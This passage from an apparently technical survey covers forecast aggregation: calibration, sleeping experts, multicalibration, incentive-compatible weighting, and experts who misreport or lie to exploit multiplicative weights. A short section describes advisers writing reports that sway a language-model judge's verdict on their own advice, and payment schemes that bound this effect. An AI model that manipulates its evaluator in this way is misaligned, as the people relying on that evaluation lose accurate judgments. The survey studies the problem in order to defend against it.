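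The weights come from a lopsided expert algorithm, whose regret is at most a constant against the calibeating table and of order √(*T* ln *T*) against the calibration table. For yes-or-no events, the aggregator therefore keeps the calibeating bound of order ln *N* + *Q* ln *T*, while its total calibration error is of order √*T*, up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the average calibration error is 0.01 a round after 10,000 rounds. Because the error is a squared difference, this corresponds to a typical gap of ten percentage points between forecasts and frequencies, which falls to about three points after a million rounds. The best known algorithms for calibration alone have a total error of order *T*^(1/3), and Chen and colleagues leave open whether an aggregator can match that rate while also calibeating at the best rate.

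They state their results for an adversary who knows the algorithm but fixes all forecasts and outcomes before the game starts. Foster and Hart's deterministic rule for one forecaster doesn't need this restriction, so it also covers a forecaster who reacts to the aggregator's forecasts.

### Low regret within every group

None of these guarantees is stated per domain. An aggregator can calibeat a forecaster who always predicts 0.5 by also predicting 0.5, whatever happens in the two domains.

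Sleeping experts give one kind of guarantee for each domain, which this literature calls a *group*. In *Advancing subgroup fairness via sleeping experts*, Blum and Lykouris (2019) consider decisions such as whether to give someone a loan. Each applicant may belong to several groups, and each group may have its own prediction rules. Blum and Lykouris turn each rule into a specialist that is awake only for members of its group. If several groups use the same rule, each group gets its own copy. Rules for the whole population are always awake.

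Awake regret against a group's specialist is then exactly the regret on that group's members, so bounds like the earlier one for losses between 0 and 1 carry over. If *T*(*g*) is the number of people from group *g* and *N* is the total number of specialists, the regret is of order

$$\sqrt{T(g)\ln N}$$

for every group at once, even when the groups overlap.

The result depends on counting each mistake equally in every group that a person belongs to. Blum and Lykouris show that the goal can be impossible if each group's error is instead the average of its false positive rate and its false negative rate. For example, suppose two groups share 100 indistinguishable people, half of whom will repay a loan. The first group also has 900 people who will certainly repay, and the second has 900 who certainly won't. Approving the 100 gives the first group a false positive rate of 100%, since all its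 non-payers are among them. Rejecting them gives the second group a false negative rate of 100%, since all its payers are among them. The first group's average error is therefore lower if the lender rejects the 100, and the second's is lower if the lender approves them. Each group could have an average error rate of 0.026 on its own, but deciding by a coin flip gives both about 0.26.

### Learning group guarantees from a fixed dataset

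Tosh and Hsu (2021), in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning*, show that sleeping experts are also useful for predictors that learn from a dataset once and then stop learning. They create a specialist for every pair of a rule and a group, feed the training examples to a sleeping-experts algorithm one at a time, and save its weights at every step. To predict a new case, they pick a saved step at random, pick an awake specialist according to the weights from that step, and use that specialist's rule.

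If the examples are independent draws from one distribution, the excess error over the best rule for a group is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(\text{rules}\times\text{groups})}{\text{training examples from the group}}}.$$

With 1,000 rules and 100 groups, this is 0.034 for a group with 10,000 examples and 0.34 for one with 100. The actual theorem has a leading constant of 60. With the same numbers of rules and groups and 95% confidence, it guarantees an excess error below 1, the largest possible loss, only for groups with more than about 110,000 examples. The formula is therefore a better guide to how error shrinks with group size than to how large the error will be.

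Tosh and Hsu also give a simpler method that produces an ordered list of exceptions. It starts with the best overall rule, then repeatedly looks for a group in which another rule does clearly better and puts "in this group, use that rule" at the top of the list. Each addition lowers the overall training error by at least a fixed amount, so the process stops. The list is easy to read, but its guaranteed error shrinks only with the cube root of the amount of data.

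The error can fall much faster in favourable groups. Tosh and Hsu proved this for groups with a perfect rule, using a different algorithm. In October 2026, Sun and colleagues replaced perfection with a weaker condition. Let *D* be the aggregator's loss minus that of the group's best rule. The condition is that, for some constant γ and every possible set of weights,

$$\mathbb{E}[D^2]\le\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[D]$$

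over the group's members. It means that an aggregator which is nearly as good as the best rule must also nearly always have the same loss, so there is little noise left to average out. For yes-or-no predictions, the condition holds with γ = 1/(2β) if the group's best rule is the best possible one and the probability of "yes" is always at least β away from one half. If that probability is never between 0.4 and 0.6, γ is 5. The excess error for the group of 10,000 then falls from 0.034 to about 0.007, again without constants.

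Sun and colleagues also construct cases where every group's best rule is ahead on average over its group, yet no learner can do better than the slower rate.

### Multicalibration

Low regret in every group still doesn't guarantee calibration in any of them, because a group's best rule may itself be miscalibrated. *Multicalibration* requires calibration directly, within every group and for every forecast value. Lee, Noarov and colleagues (2022), in *Online Minimax Multiobjective Optimization*, divide the forecasts into *n* buckets and require that

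$$\frac1T\,\Big|\sum_{t\,:\,t\in g,\ p_t\in\text{bucket } i}(y_t-p_t)\Big|\le\alpha$$

for every group *g* and every bucket *i*. The forecaster who always says 0.5 has an error of zero over the whole population. In the 80% domain, each forecast is off by 0.3 on average and the domain covers half the rounds, so α can't be below 0.15.

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced multicalibration as a protection against discrimination. It proved that, for any collection of large groups, there is a multicalibrated predictor only slightly more complex than a description of the groups.

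Lee and colleagues' online algorithm keeps a running total of the errors for each group and bucket, counting forecasts that are too high and too low separately. The larger a total grows, the more weight it gets. The aggregator then randomises its forecast so that the weighted sum of the new errors stays small in expectation, whichever outcome occurs. With *G* groups and a fine enough grid of forecasts, the expected α is at most about

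$$4\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2Gn)}{T}}.$$

Multicalibration also yields calibeating. Lee and colleagues group days by a forecaster's forecast, so that all the days when the forecaster says 0.7 form one group. If the aggregator is calibrated within every such group, it has already used almost all the information in the forecaster's forecasts, so the aggregator's Brier score must be close to or better than the forecaster's refinement score. If the aggregator is also calibrated on the overlaps between these groups and the original ones, it calibeats every forecaster within every original group.

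Calibration within groups corrects the linear pool in the rain example. Each forecaster defines two groups, the days when they say 0.8 and the days when they say 0.2, so there are four in total. To be exactly calibrated in all four, the aggregator must forecast 0.94 when both say 0.8, 0.5 when they disagree and 0.06 when both say 0.2. But calibration in such groups can miss a pattern that depends on the combination of inputs. Suppose it rains exactly when two instruments disagree, and neither instrument's reading alone helps predict rain. A constant forecast of 0.5 is then calibrated in all four groups, although forecasts with a separate bin for each combination of readings would predict the rain perfectly.

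A group can also be the set of rounds when a given specialist is awake. This helps with the pair of specialists who were each calibrated on their own days even though rain was much rarer when both were awake. An aggregator that is calibrated on the second specialist's days can't keep forecasting 0.6 on those days if it rains on half of them. Ten specialists give ten such groups, and with ten buckets and a million rounds the bound on α is 0.009. The bound rises only to 0.013 if each of the 1,023 possible sets of awake specialists gets its own group.

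### The price of small groups

The bound is weaker than it looks, because α is an average over all rounds. With 100 groups, ten buckets and a million rounds, the bound on α is 0.011, which allows a total error of about 11,000 in each group and bucket. A group with 10,000 members can't have a total error above 10,000, so the bound doesn't constrain its error at all. For a group of 500,000 spread evenly over the buckets, the forecasts in a bucket could still be off by 22 percentage points.

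The combined guarantee of calibeating within groups is weaker still. Lee and colleagues note that it eventually becomes meaningful for any group that makes up more than 1/√*T* of the rounds. But with one forecaster, 11 forecast values and ten buckets, the bound on the excess Brier score is still above 1 after a million rounds, even for the whole population. An algorithm may do much better than its bound in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

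*Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that no algorithm can guarantee an error that grows more slowly than *T*^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. Existing algorithms already achieve this rate, up to the same kind of factors. Error here means the absolute error summed over the forecast values, in the group where that sum is largest.

The exponent comes from balancing rounding error against random variation. Suppose an aggregator knows the true probability in each of *T* rounds and rounds it to the nearest multiple of 1/*m*. Rounding adds a total error of up to about *T*/*m*. Each of the *m* values also gets about *T*/*m* outcomes, whose random variation adds about √(*T*/*m*) per value, or √(*mT*) in all. The two errors are equal when *m* is *T*^(1/3), which makes each *T*^(2/3). For a million rounds, this is 10,000, or 0.01 per round.

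Overall calibration is strictly easier, because an aggregator can reduce its calibration error by sometimes announcing a probability other than the true one, even when the true one is available. A forecast that is deliberately too high can offset an earlier error in the same bin. The lower-bound proof prevents such offsetting with only three groups, made up of the rounds when the forecast is well above the true probability, well below it or close to it. Deliberate errors then accumulate in the first two groups, and noise accumulates in the third. These groups depend on the forecast. When there are only a few groups and they depend only on the case, the aggregator can run a separate copy of a calibration algorithm for each combination of group memberships (up to 1,024 copies for ten groups), and the error grows no faster than for overall calibration.

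There is a similar gap when learning from a fixed dataset. According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026), reaching an average calibration error of ε takes about 1/ε² examples for overall calibration. Multicalibration takes about 1/ε³, unless the number of groups stays fixed as ε shrinks. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an error of 0.01 requires 10,000 examples for overall calibration and a million for multicalibration.

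### Unnamed domains and missing outcomes

The algorithm's guarantees apply only to groups that someone has specified. Tosh and Hsu discuss a system that reads medical images and makes most of its mistakes on a rare, aggressive type of lung cancer. If nobody has listed that type as a group, the system's good average performance can hide the problem. In theory, listing more groups weakens the guarantees only slightly, and some guarantees extend to infinite families of groups that are simple enough. But the algorithm needs to be given each case's groups when it makes its forecast, and the doctor may not yet know the cancer type. Blum and Lykouris's algorithm can add a group's specialist later, but the guarantee for that group then covers only the cases that follow.

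The algorithms also need to see the outcomes, but a lender that rejects an application never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid. Blum and Lykouris deal with this by learning the outcomes of some randomly chosen cases, at a cost, and give three methods with different weaknesses. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with ten groups and a million applicants, the three bounds for a group of 10,000 are about 4,700, 1,000 and 10,000, compared with 100 when the lender sees every outcome. For a group of 100, all three bounds are at least as large as the largest possible loss.

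False outcomes, unlike missing ones, leave no visible gap in the record. Suppose the event happens 80% of the time in one domain, but somebody falsifies the reports so that it appears to happen half the time. The forecasts there will settle at 0.5 and pass every calibration check.

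## Game-theoretic results: experts who want influence

The bounds on regret and calibeating hold however the experts choose their reports, but they compare the aggregator with those reports, not with the experts' beliefs. Suppose an expert thinks an event has probability 0.49 but reports 0, and the event happens. Under *absolute loss*, the distance between the forecast and the outcome, the report has a loss of 1, while the belief would have had a loss of 0.51. An aggregator can therefore match the best reports and still do far worse than the best beliefs would have.

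Experts may misreport in this way if they care about their weight. FiveThirtyEight, a site that combined opinion polls, also published ratings of the pollsters, and a pollster with a low rating could lose business.

### Which updates reward honesty

In *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017) add one step to the usual prediction game. Each expert first forms a private belief, then reports a probability that may differ from it. After the outcome, the aggregator multiplies the expert's weight by a positive factor that depends only on the report and the outcome. The expert chooses the report that maximises its expected weight under its own belief.

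The expert can't change the weight it already has, so it maximises the expected factor. Honesty is therefore guaranteed to be a best choice if and only if the factor is a proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, collusion doesn't help either, because each report affects only one expert's factor, so a group maximises its total expected weight when every member is honest.

Experts who want to maximize their weight report their beliefs if the weight is multiplied by 1 minus a small multiple of their Brier score. If the factor uses absolute loss instead, they round their reports to 0 or 1. For example, an expert who believes 0.7 expects an absolute loss of 0.42 from reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 from reporting 1. Rounding can destroy useful information. If one expert believes 0.49 and another is certain the event will happen, they report 0 and 1, and the equally weighted average is 0.5.

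An aggregator that cares about absolute loss could still use the Brier score to update the weights. The experts would be honest, but the weights would reward the wrong thing. Take three experts with equal starting weights and a small step size:

- For 800 rounds, A says 0.5, B says 0 and C says 1, and the adversary makes B and C wrong in turn. Each expert has a total absolute loss of 400. But A's total Brier score is 200 and the others' is 400, so A has the most weight.
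- For the next 100 rounds, A says 1, B says 0, C says 0.5, and the outcome is always 0. A's total Brier score rises only to 300, so A still outweighs B.

The weighted average is never on the right side of 0.5, so the aggregator loses at least 450 over the 900 rounds, while B loses 400. Lengthening both stages makes the regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

Every strictly proper rule has this weakness, because an expert who believes the probability is 0.5 must expect to score best by reporting 0.5. Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that no algorithm in the class they study has vanishing regret under absolute loss, even if it randomises. The class includes algorithms that multiply experts' weights by a rule that makes honest reporting optimal and, under mild technical conditions, algorithms whose rule does not. The best guarantee Roughgarden and Schrijvers find is a loss of about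 2.62 times the best expert's, whereas the ratio can approach 1 when experts are honest.

Results in the simulations were much better than the worst case. Ten experts switched at random between being well informed and badly informed. After 10,000 rounds, the honest updates had lost about 2% more than the best expert, while the standard update, with experts rounding their reports, had lost 15% to 20% more.

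### Bayesian weighting rewards exaggeration

Bayes' rule multiplies an expert's weight by the probability the expert gave to the outcome. This factor equals 1 minus the absolute loss, so it isn't a proper score. Its logarithm is proper, but an expert who wants a large expected weight doesn't maximise the logarithm.

Suppose an expert with very little weight believes an event has probability *b* = 0.7, and the pool's forecast is *q* = 0.6. If the expert reports *r*, it expects its weight to grow by a factor of

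$$b\,\frac{r}{q}+(1-b)\,\frac{1-r}{1-q}.$$

An honest report of 0.7 gives 1.04, and a report of 1 gives 1.17. The formula is linear in *r*, so the best report is 1 if the expert's belief is above the pool's forecast and 0 if it is below. An aggregator could learn to undo a consistent exaggeration, as in calibeating, but here experts with beliefs of 0.7 and 0.95 both report 1, so the aggregator can't distinguish them from their reports.

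An expert who exaggerates this way has a 30% risk of permanently losing all its weight, because a weight of zero never recovers under Bayes' rule. An expert who maximised the expected logarithm of its weight would therefore report 0.7. Bayesian weighting is safe when experts want steady long-run growth in their weight, but not when they have little to lose.

An expert with more weight also moves the pool. If the other experts' combined forecast is *q*, the expert's expected weight is highest when its report brings the whole pool to odds of

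$$\sqrt{\frac{b}{1-b}\cdot\frac{q}{1-q}},$$

which is halfway between the two sets of log odds. With *b* = 0.7 and *q* = 0.6, this is a pooled forecast of 0.652, and the best report depends on the expert's weight:

| Expert's share of the weight | Best report |
|---|---|
| Below 0.13 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 |

An expert with little weight exaggerates, and a dominant one moves its report towards the others to protect its lead.

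### An update based on relative loss

These calculations use an expert's share of the total weight, since doubling every raw weight gives nobody more influence. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, also assume that experts want to maximize this share. Under this assumption, a factor based on the Brier score no longer guarantees honesty. Suppose one expert believes the event has probability 0.5 and several others report 0. If the event happens, the others lose weight, so each unit of raw weight becomes a larger share of the total. The expert therefore gains by reporting more than 0.5, which leaves it with more raw weight in that case.

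Their solution, called Weighted-Score Update, compares each expert's loss with the weighted average loss:

$$\pi_i^{\text{new}}=\pi_i\Big(1-\eta\big(\ell_i-\textstyle\sum_j \pi_j\ell_j\big)\Big).$$

Here π is an expert's share, ℓ is its loss and η is the step size. The new shares add up to 1 without rescaling. In the formula, an expert's own loss is multiplied by a constant that its report can't change, so with any proper loss the expert does best by being honest. In the earlier example, if everyone else says 0.6, the low-weight expert expects its share to be multiplied by 1 + 0.01η if it is honest and by 1 − 0.08η if it reports 1.

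For *K* experts and *T* rounds, the regret is at most 2√(*T* ln *K*). With 1,000 experts and a million rounds, that is about 5,260, or 0.005 a round. Without an incentive requirement, the bound for the Brier score was 3.5 in total. Freeman and colleagues leave open whether an incentive-compatible algorithm can come closer to that bound.

They tested the update on forecasts that members of the public submitted to FiveThirtyEight's American football contest. Its regret was almost identical to that of a similar multiplicative algorithm with no incentive guarantee, but worse than that of Hedge, which has the best regret guarantee for the Brier score. Every algorithm received the same recorded forecasts, so the experiment measured how much accuracy was lost by using the new update, not whether it would have made people more honest. The experiment also excluded everyone who had skipped a game.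 In the 2018–19 season, only 302 of the 15,702 participants had forecast all 267 games.

### Experts who plan ahead

Weighted-Score Update guarantees honesty only for experts who care about their weight in the next round. Freeman and colleagues give an example in which an expert who looks two rounds ahead does slightly better by reporting 0.699 instead of 0.7.

Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, show that a standard algorithm, multiplicative weights, nearly solves this problem. It gives each expert a weight proportional to *e* to the power of −η times its total Brier score. If η is below 1/4, any report more than 4η away from the expert's belief is *strictly dominated*: some other report is better whatever the other experts do. When the step size η is small, an expert's chance of selection falls almost linearly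 as its Brier score rises, so maximising that chance nearly minimises the score.

With a suitable η, the regret against the experts' beliefs is at most 2√(10*T* ln *K*) if no expert uses a strictly dominated strategy. For 1,000 experts and a million rounds, reports must be within about 0.003 of beliefs, and the regret is at most 0.017 per round. Over a 267-game season with 100 experts, however, the theorem guarantees only that reports are within 0.17 of beliefs.

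Experts may value their weight in some future rounds more than in others, so the result covers an expert who mainly wants influence on a particular day. But the model requires every expert to care at least slightly about some later selection, even after the final round. This rules out an expert who builds trust, exploits it once and doesn't care what happens next. Experts must also treat events as independent, keep their beliefs whatever others report, and make plans that don't react to others' later reports. Frongillo and colleagues conjecture that the last restriction is unnecessary.

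Choosing several experts at once raises a computational problem. There are about 75 million ways to choose five experts from 100, too many to give each group its own weight. Sadeghi and Fazel (2023), in *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts*, offer two alternatives for an aggregator that values the chosen experts' average performance:

- One adds random noise to each expert's total loss and picks the *m* lowest. With a suitable noise distribution, such as the Laplace distribution, reports stay close to beliefs, and the regret is of order √(*T* ln(*K*/*m*)).
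- The other fills the *m* places one at a time, with a separate copy of Weighted-Score Update for each place. Honesty is then exactly optimal for the next round, but the regret bound is larger by a factor of roughly √*m*.

The two methods had similar regret on the 284 games of the 2022–23 football season. The bound for the noisy method allows misreports of up to 0.26 when it chooses five experts out of 100 over that season. Sadeghi and Fazel simulated misreporting by adding random errors of the permitted size to the recorded forecasts, which is a weak substitute for misreports by people trying to win. Their test again excluded anyone who had skipped a game, leaving 274 of 9,982 forecasters.

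### Competitions with a single prize

Many forecasting competitions give the prize to whoever has the best total score. This rewards risk-taking even if the score is proper. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which one forecaster believes an event has probability 0.8 and another believes it has probability 0.9. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has probability 0.2. If she instead reports more than 0.9, she wins if the event happens, so she raises her estimated chance of winning to 0.8.

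Some competitors reason this way. In 2017, the data science platform Kaggle hosted a competition to predict college basketball games. The winner said he had modelled his rivals' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the submission with the best chance of a prize.

Exaggeration can sometimes help the aggregator. Witkowski and colleagues cite a model in which a simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than a simple average of honest ones. This fits the earlier result that averaging calibrated forecasts makes the pool underconfident. An aggregator that already corrects for underconfidence would do better with honest reports.

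They also prove that a competition can make honesty strictly best only if it uses chance to pick the winner. A deterministic rule has only finitely many results, so it can't respond to every small change in a probability. They propose a lottery instead. With two forecasters, each wins with probability one half plus half the difference between their scores, where a score is 1 minus the Brier score. The forecaster who believes 0.8 now expects to win with probability 0.505 if she is honest and 0.485 if she reports 1, so she has no reason to exaggerate. However, the lottery barely favours the better forecaster on a single event.

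A competition with many events can run a separate lottery on each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries, but this needs a lot of data. Frongillo and colleagues compare how many events different methods need to choose a forecaster whose mean squared error, measured against the true probabilities, is within 0.1 of the best. For 100 forecasters and 95% confidence, their bounds are about 444,000 events for the repeated lottery and 166,000 for multiplicative weights, under which forecasters' reports are only approximately honest. If everyone were honest, choosing the forecaster with the top score would need about 1,500 events. The 2017 Kaggle competition had 442 entrants and the equivalent of 2,278 events.

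*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that an ordinary competition can fail to make forecasters honest however long it lasts, contrary to what was commonly believed. In the paper's counterexample, one forecaster knows which outcome of each event is likely, and the others know nothing and forecast 0.5.

Suppose the likely side has probability 0.9 in each event. If the informed forecaster reports 0.9, she beats the others only if the likely side wins more than 70% of the events. If she hedges by reporting 0.7, it has to win only more than 60%. Hedging worsens her expected score but makes it less variable, and she is far enough ahead to accept the worse expected score. The thresholds are the same for any number of events.

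Monroe and colleagues prove that with at least 32 such events, no equilibrium has everyone reporting close to their beliefs. But a forecaster gains very little by hedging. Over 32 events, it lowers her chance of losing to forecasters who all report 0.5 from about 1 in 1,200 to 1 in 180,000. A forecaster with even a slight preference for honesty, or for a good score, might not hedge.

Monroe and colleagues also find conditions under which two rivals report almost honestly. Each must be quite uncertain about the other's reports and believe the contest is close, with a chance of winning roughly between 0.2 and 0.8. Adding events makes honesty easier while the contest stays close, but it also reveals differences in skill, so a contest between unequal forecasters stops being close. With more than two strong rivals, each has to beat the best of the rest, so they expect forecasters to exaggerate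 again.

### Choosing when to speak

None of these models lets an expert abstain, so their theorems don't cover a specialist that chooses when to predict. The scoring formulas still show some of its incentives.

Ranking experts by their average Brier score, where lower is better, rewards them for skipping hard questions. An honest expert with belief *p* expects a score of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at a belief of 0.5 and 0.0475 at 0.95. Suppose half the questions are hard, with a belief of 0.5, and half are easy, with a belief of 0.95. An expert who answers everything averages 0.149, while one who answers only the easy questions averages 0.0475. The second expert would also outrank a rival who knew more about the hard questions and answered every question.

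An expert with an average Brier score of 0.10 improves it only by answering questions on which its belief is above 0.89 or below 0.11. As its average falls, it becomes more selective. Using total scores instead of averages doesn't solve the problem. If the lowest total loss wins, the best strategy is never to answer. If experts instead earn 1 minus the Brier score for each answer, they should answer everything, since even an expert who knows nothing earns 0.75 by saying 0.5.

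Scoring each answer relative to the pool works better. Let the expert earn the pool's Brier score minus its own, and nothing when it sleeps. If the pool's forecast is *q* and the expert honestly reports *p*, it expects to earn

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(q-y)^2-(p-y)^2\big]=(p-q)^2,$$

where *y* is the outcome. This is never negative, so an honest expert doesn't expect to gain by staying silent. It earns most where the pool is most wrong, not where the question is easiest. A belief of 0.5 against a pool at 0.8 is worth 0.09, while a belief of 0.95 against a pool at 0.94 is worth 0.0001.

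Bayes' rule has a similar property. An honest expert with little weight expects that weight to grow by a factor of 1 + (*p* − *q*)²/(*q*(1 − *q*)), which is 1.04 in the earlier example. Bayesian weighting therefore gives such an expert a reason to exaggerate its view but not to hide it.

Weighted-Score Update also extends to specialists if, as in SBayes, weight moves only among the awake experts. The aggregator compares each one's loss with the awake experts' weighted average. The original regret proof, restricted to awake rounds, then limits the awake regret against a specialist that was awake for *T*ᵢ rounds to

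$$\frac{\ln K}{\eta}+\eta\,T_i.$$

An expert who cares only about the next round still does best by being honest whenever it speaks.

The argument that an expert benefits from speaking has a gap, however, because it assumes that the expert would still believe *p* after seeing *q*. Suppose a specialist's instrument is right 80% of the time and the pool's is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. If the specialist must commit before seeing the pool's forecast, it expects a Brier score of 0.16 against the pool's 0.09, so it stays silent. Yet combining the two instruments would reduce the Brier score to 0.075.

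If the specialist sees the pool's forecast first, it can combine both pieces of evidence in its report. Its expected reward is then 0.015, equal to the improvement it brings. The rule still gives no incentive to an expert that doesn't care about its standing.

The pool in this comparison must also exclude the expert's own report. Suppose an expert with half the weight believes 0.5 and the others report 0.8. If the pool includes the expert's report, an honest report earns an expected 0.0225. A report of 0.6 earns 0.03, because it worsens the pool's score more than the expert's own.

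### Advice that influences its own evaluation

An expert may also influence what counts as the outcome. For example, if a language model reads several advisers' reports, chooses a plan and later judges whose advice was right, an adviser could write its report to sway that judgment. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) calculates how much of this influence a payment scheme can withstand and still reward honest reports.

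The *margin* is the least an adviser would expect to lose by being dishonest under a reference verdict that the adviser's report can't directly affect. If the actual verdict's probabilities differ from the reference ones by at most ε, and the verdict can change the adviser's payment by at most *L*, the margin falls by at most 2*L*ε. For example, if payments range from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05, honesty remains best as long as the original margin was above 0.1.

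No smaller bound is possible. Suppose the reference verdict is "yes" half the time, and an adviser earns 1 for predicting the verdict correctly. If predicting "yes" makes that verdict more likely by ε, the adviser gains ε by predicting it. If the judge is instead biased towards "yes" by ε whatever the adviser says, predicting "yes" is correct with probability ½ + ε and predicting "no" with probability ½ − ε, so predicting "yes" earns 2ε more on average. An adviser can therefore profit from pandering to a biased judge without influencing the judge.

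The Brier score is less sensitive near an honest report. If an adviser raises its forecast from 0.5 to 0.6 and the probability of a "yes" verdict also rises to 0.6, its expected score improves only from 0.25 to 0.24. If both shift from 0.5 by ε, the gain is ε².

Advisers may also want a particular decision, as a vendor wants to win a contract. If that interest is worth at most *D*, an adviser has no incentive to be dishonest when the margin exceeds *D* + 2*L*ε. Multiplying all payments can outweigh the outside interest but not the influence on the verdict, because the margin and 2*L*ε grow in proportion. With a margin of 0.15, *L* = 1, ε = 0.05 and *D* = 0.5, any multiple above ten is enough. If ε is 0.08, no multiple is enough, because 2*L*ε is 0.16, which exceeds the margin.

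Della Penna recommends letting each report affect the decision but not the verdict that determines its author's payment. Separate calls to a language model don't achieve this if the judge still sees the adviser's report or a summary based on it. Outside testing can't certify that ε is small when verdicts can take many forms, so the judge's design has to limit ε, for instance by adding enough randomness that no single report can change the verdict much.

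## Worst-case results: experts who want to cause harm

An aggregator can satisfy its regret bound and still get the one forecast that matters badly wrong. In the earlier eleven-round example, the steady expert gave the event that happened probability 0.6 every time, and the other, here called the liar, gave it 0.9 for ten rounds and then 0.01. The log losses are:

| | Rounds 1–10 | Round 11 | Total |
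|---|---|---|---|
| Steady expert | 5.11 | 0.51 | 5.62 |
| Liar | 1.05 | 4.61 | 5.66 |
| Aggregator | 1.73 | 3.91 | 5.64 |

The aggregator's regret against the steady expert is well within the bound of ln 2, or 0.69, but regret weights every round equally. If officials use the eleventh forecast to decide whether to evacuate a town, and it matters 100 times as much as each of the others, the weighted losses are 393 for the aggregator and 56 for the steady expert.

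The liar must first build up weight over good rounds. Each good round multiplies its weight relative to the steady expert's by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and each lie divides that ratio by 60, so about ten good rounds offset one lie. After 100 good rounds, the liar could lie ten times in a row and still have more than 97% of the weight before each lie.

An aggregator with access to each round's stake can limit the damage a liar does. Before updating the weights, it raises each expert's probability to the power of the round's stake divided by the largest stake, which is 1/100 in the first ten rounds. The liar then enters the eleventh round with only 51% of the weight. The aggregator forecasts 0.30 instead of 0.02, and its weighted loss falls from 393 to 124. The weighted regret cannot exceed the largest stake times ln 2, here 69. However, ordinary rounds now change the weights very little, and the method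 fails if only the liar knows which round has the large stake.

### One malicious expert against multiplicative weights

Unlike an expert who wants influence, a malicious expert is willing to give up its weight to cause harm. *Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert* (Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues, 2020) studies how much loss such an expert can cause. The aggregator combines two experts who predict yes or no. The honest one is right with probability μ. The malicious one knows the true outcome and decides each time whether to lie. After each round, the aggregator multiplies the weight of any expert who was wrong by a fixed factor ε. The aggregator's forecast is the share of the weight behind "yes", and its loss is the distance between forecast and outcome.

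If the malicious expert must choose all its answers in advance, lying every time is nearly its best plan. This gives the aggregator an expected loss over *N* rounds of (1 − μ)*N* plus a small remainder, and the best possible plan adds at most a term of order √(*N* ln *N*). Etesami and colleagues conclude that the algorithm isn't robust, because an expert that always lies does nearly as much damage as one with a sophisticated plan.

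The same result is more reassuring when compared with the loss of the honest expert alone, which would have been (1 − μ)*N*. With equal starting weights and ε = 1/*e*, the formula implies that constant lying adds less than 1 to that loss, however long the game lasts, because the liar loses its weight so quickly.

A malicious expert that reacts to events can do lasting damage. *Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction* (Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang, 2020) describes a simple strategy in which the malicious expert lies when it has half the weight. If the honest expert is right, the malicious expert's weight drops. It then tells the truth until the honest expert makes a mistake, which brings the malicious expert's weight back to half.

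With μ = 0.8 and ε = 1/*e*, the malicious expert's weight alternates between 0.50 and 0.27. The aggregator's average loss is 0.237 a round, compared with 0.2 for the honest expert. The malicious expert causes this extra loss by lying when its weight is high and telling the truth when its weight is low. Bayraktar and colleagues prove that no strategy can raise the long-run average loss above 1 − μ², which is 0.36 here.

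Etesami and colleagues show how to compute the best reactive strategy exactly. The number of possible histories at least doubles each round, but the malicious expert's weight depends only on how many more penalties it has had than the honest expert, so the computation takes time of order *N*³. In their simulations, the reactive strategy's advantage over plans fixed in advance grew with the number of rounds. These attacks assume that the malicious expert knows the outcome beforehand. If it knows nothing about the outcomes, answering at random gives it the best guarantee.

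Harsher penalties make the reactive attack more damaging, because the expert's weight swings further. As ε approaches zero, the average loss from the same strategy rises to 0.28. Bayraktar and colleagues limit the damage with a penalty that shrinks over time, multiplying a wrong expert's weight in round *t* by *e* to the power of −√(8 ln 2/*t*). The extra loss over *N* rounds is then at most about 1.18√*N*, whatever the malicious expert does. For a million rounds this is 1,178, compared with about 37,000 for the simple strategy against the fixed penalty.

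But small penalties also let a trusted expert keep its influence for longer after it starts lying. After a million rounds, a wrong answer lowers an expert's weight relative to a correct rival's by only 0.2%. An expert with 98% of the weight could lie about 1,650 times before its weight fell to a half, even if the honest expert was right every time. Its earlier good rounds would offset these lies when regret is calculated. The shrinking penalty therefore solves the problem of average loss but gives a trusted expert more chances to lie when the stakes are high.

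### When users lie about their losses

In the settings described so far, the aggregator sees the true outcomes. Many online services instead rely on users to report how well a recommendation worked. An algorithm that recommends well-reviewed merchants will then recommend a dishonest merchant who pays for good reviews. *Manipulation-resistant Online Learning* (Christiano, 2017) gives algorithms for this situation. In each round, the aggregator learns which user it is serving and chooses an expert. The user then reports the loss for every expert. Honest users report accurately, while the others may coordinate and report anything.

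The aim is to keep the honest users' total loss close to what it would have been if they had all followed the one expert that was best for them. The aggregator never identifies the honest users, but its guarantee holds for every group of users at once, so it also covers groups of people who share the same tastes.

Liars could do no harm if every expert slept whenever the user was dishonest. An aggregator could nearly achieve this by making a copy of each expert for every possible set of honest users, with each copy awake only when the user is in its set. The regret bound would remain manageable because it depends on the logarithm of the number of copies. But 100 users have about 10³⁰ possible sets, far too many to compute with.

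Christiano's solution is for each expert to learn when to be awake. The simplest version comes from Christiano (2016), in *Collaborative Prediction with Expert Advice*:

1. A user arrives. A small learning program for each expert looks at the expert's record with that user and sets how awake the expert is, from 0 to 1.
2. The aggregator multiplies each expert's weight by this number, rescales the results to add up to 1, and picks an expert at random with those probabilities.
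3. The user reports the losses.
4. The aggregator updates the weights as a sleeping-experts algorithm would, counting a half-awake expert as half asleep.
5. Each program moves towards "awake" if its expert did better than the aggregator according to the report, and towards "asleep" if it did worse.

The proof combines two bounds. The learning programs ensure that each expert's lead over the aggregator while awake is almost as large as its lead on the honest users. The sleeping-experts bound ensures that no expert's lead while awake can be large. No expert can therefore have a large lead on the honest users, so the honest users' regret is small.

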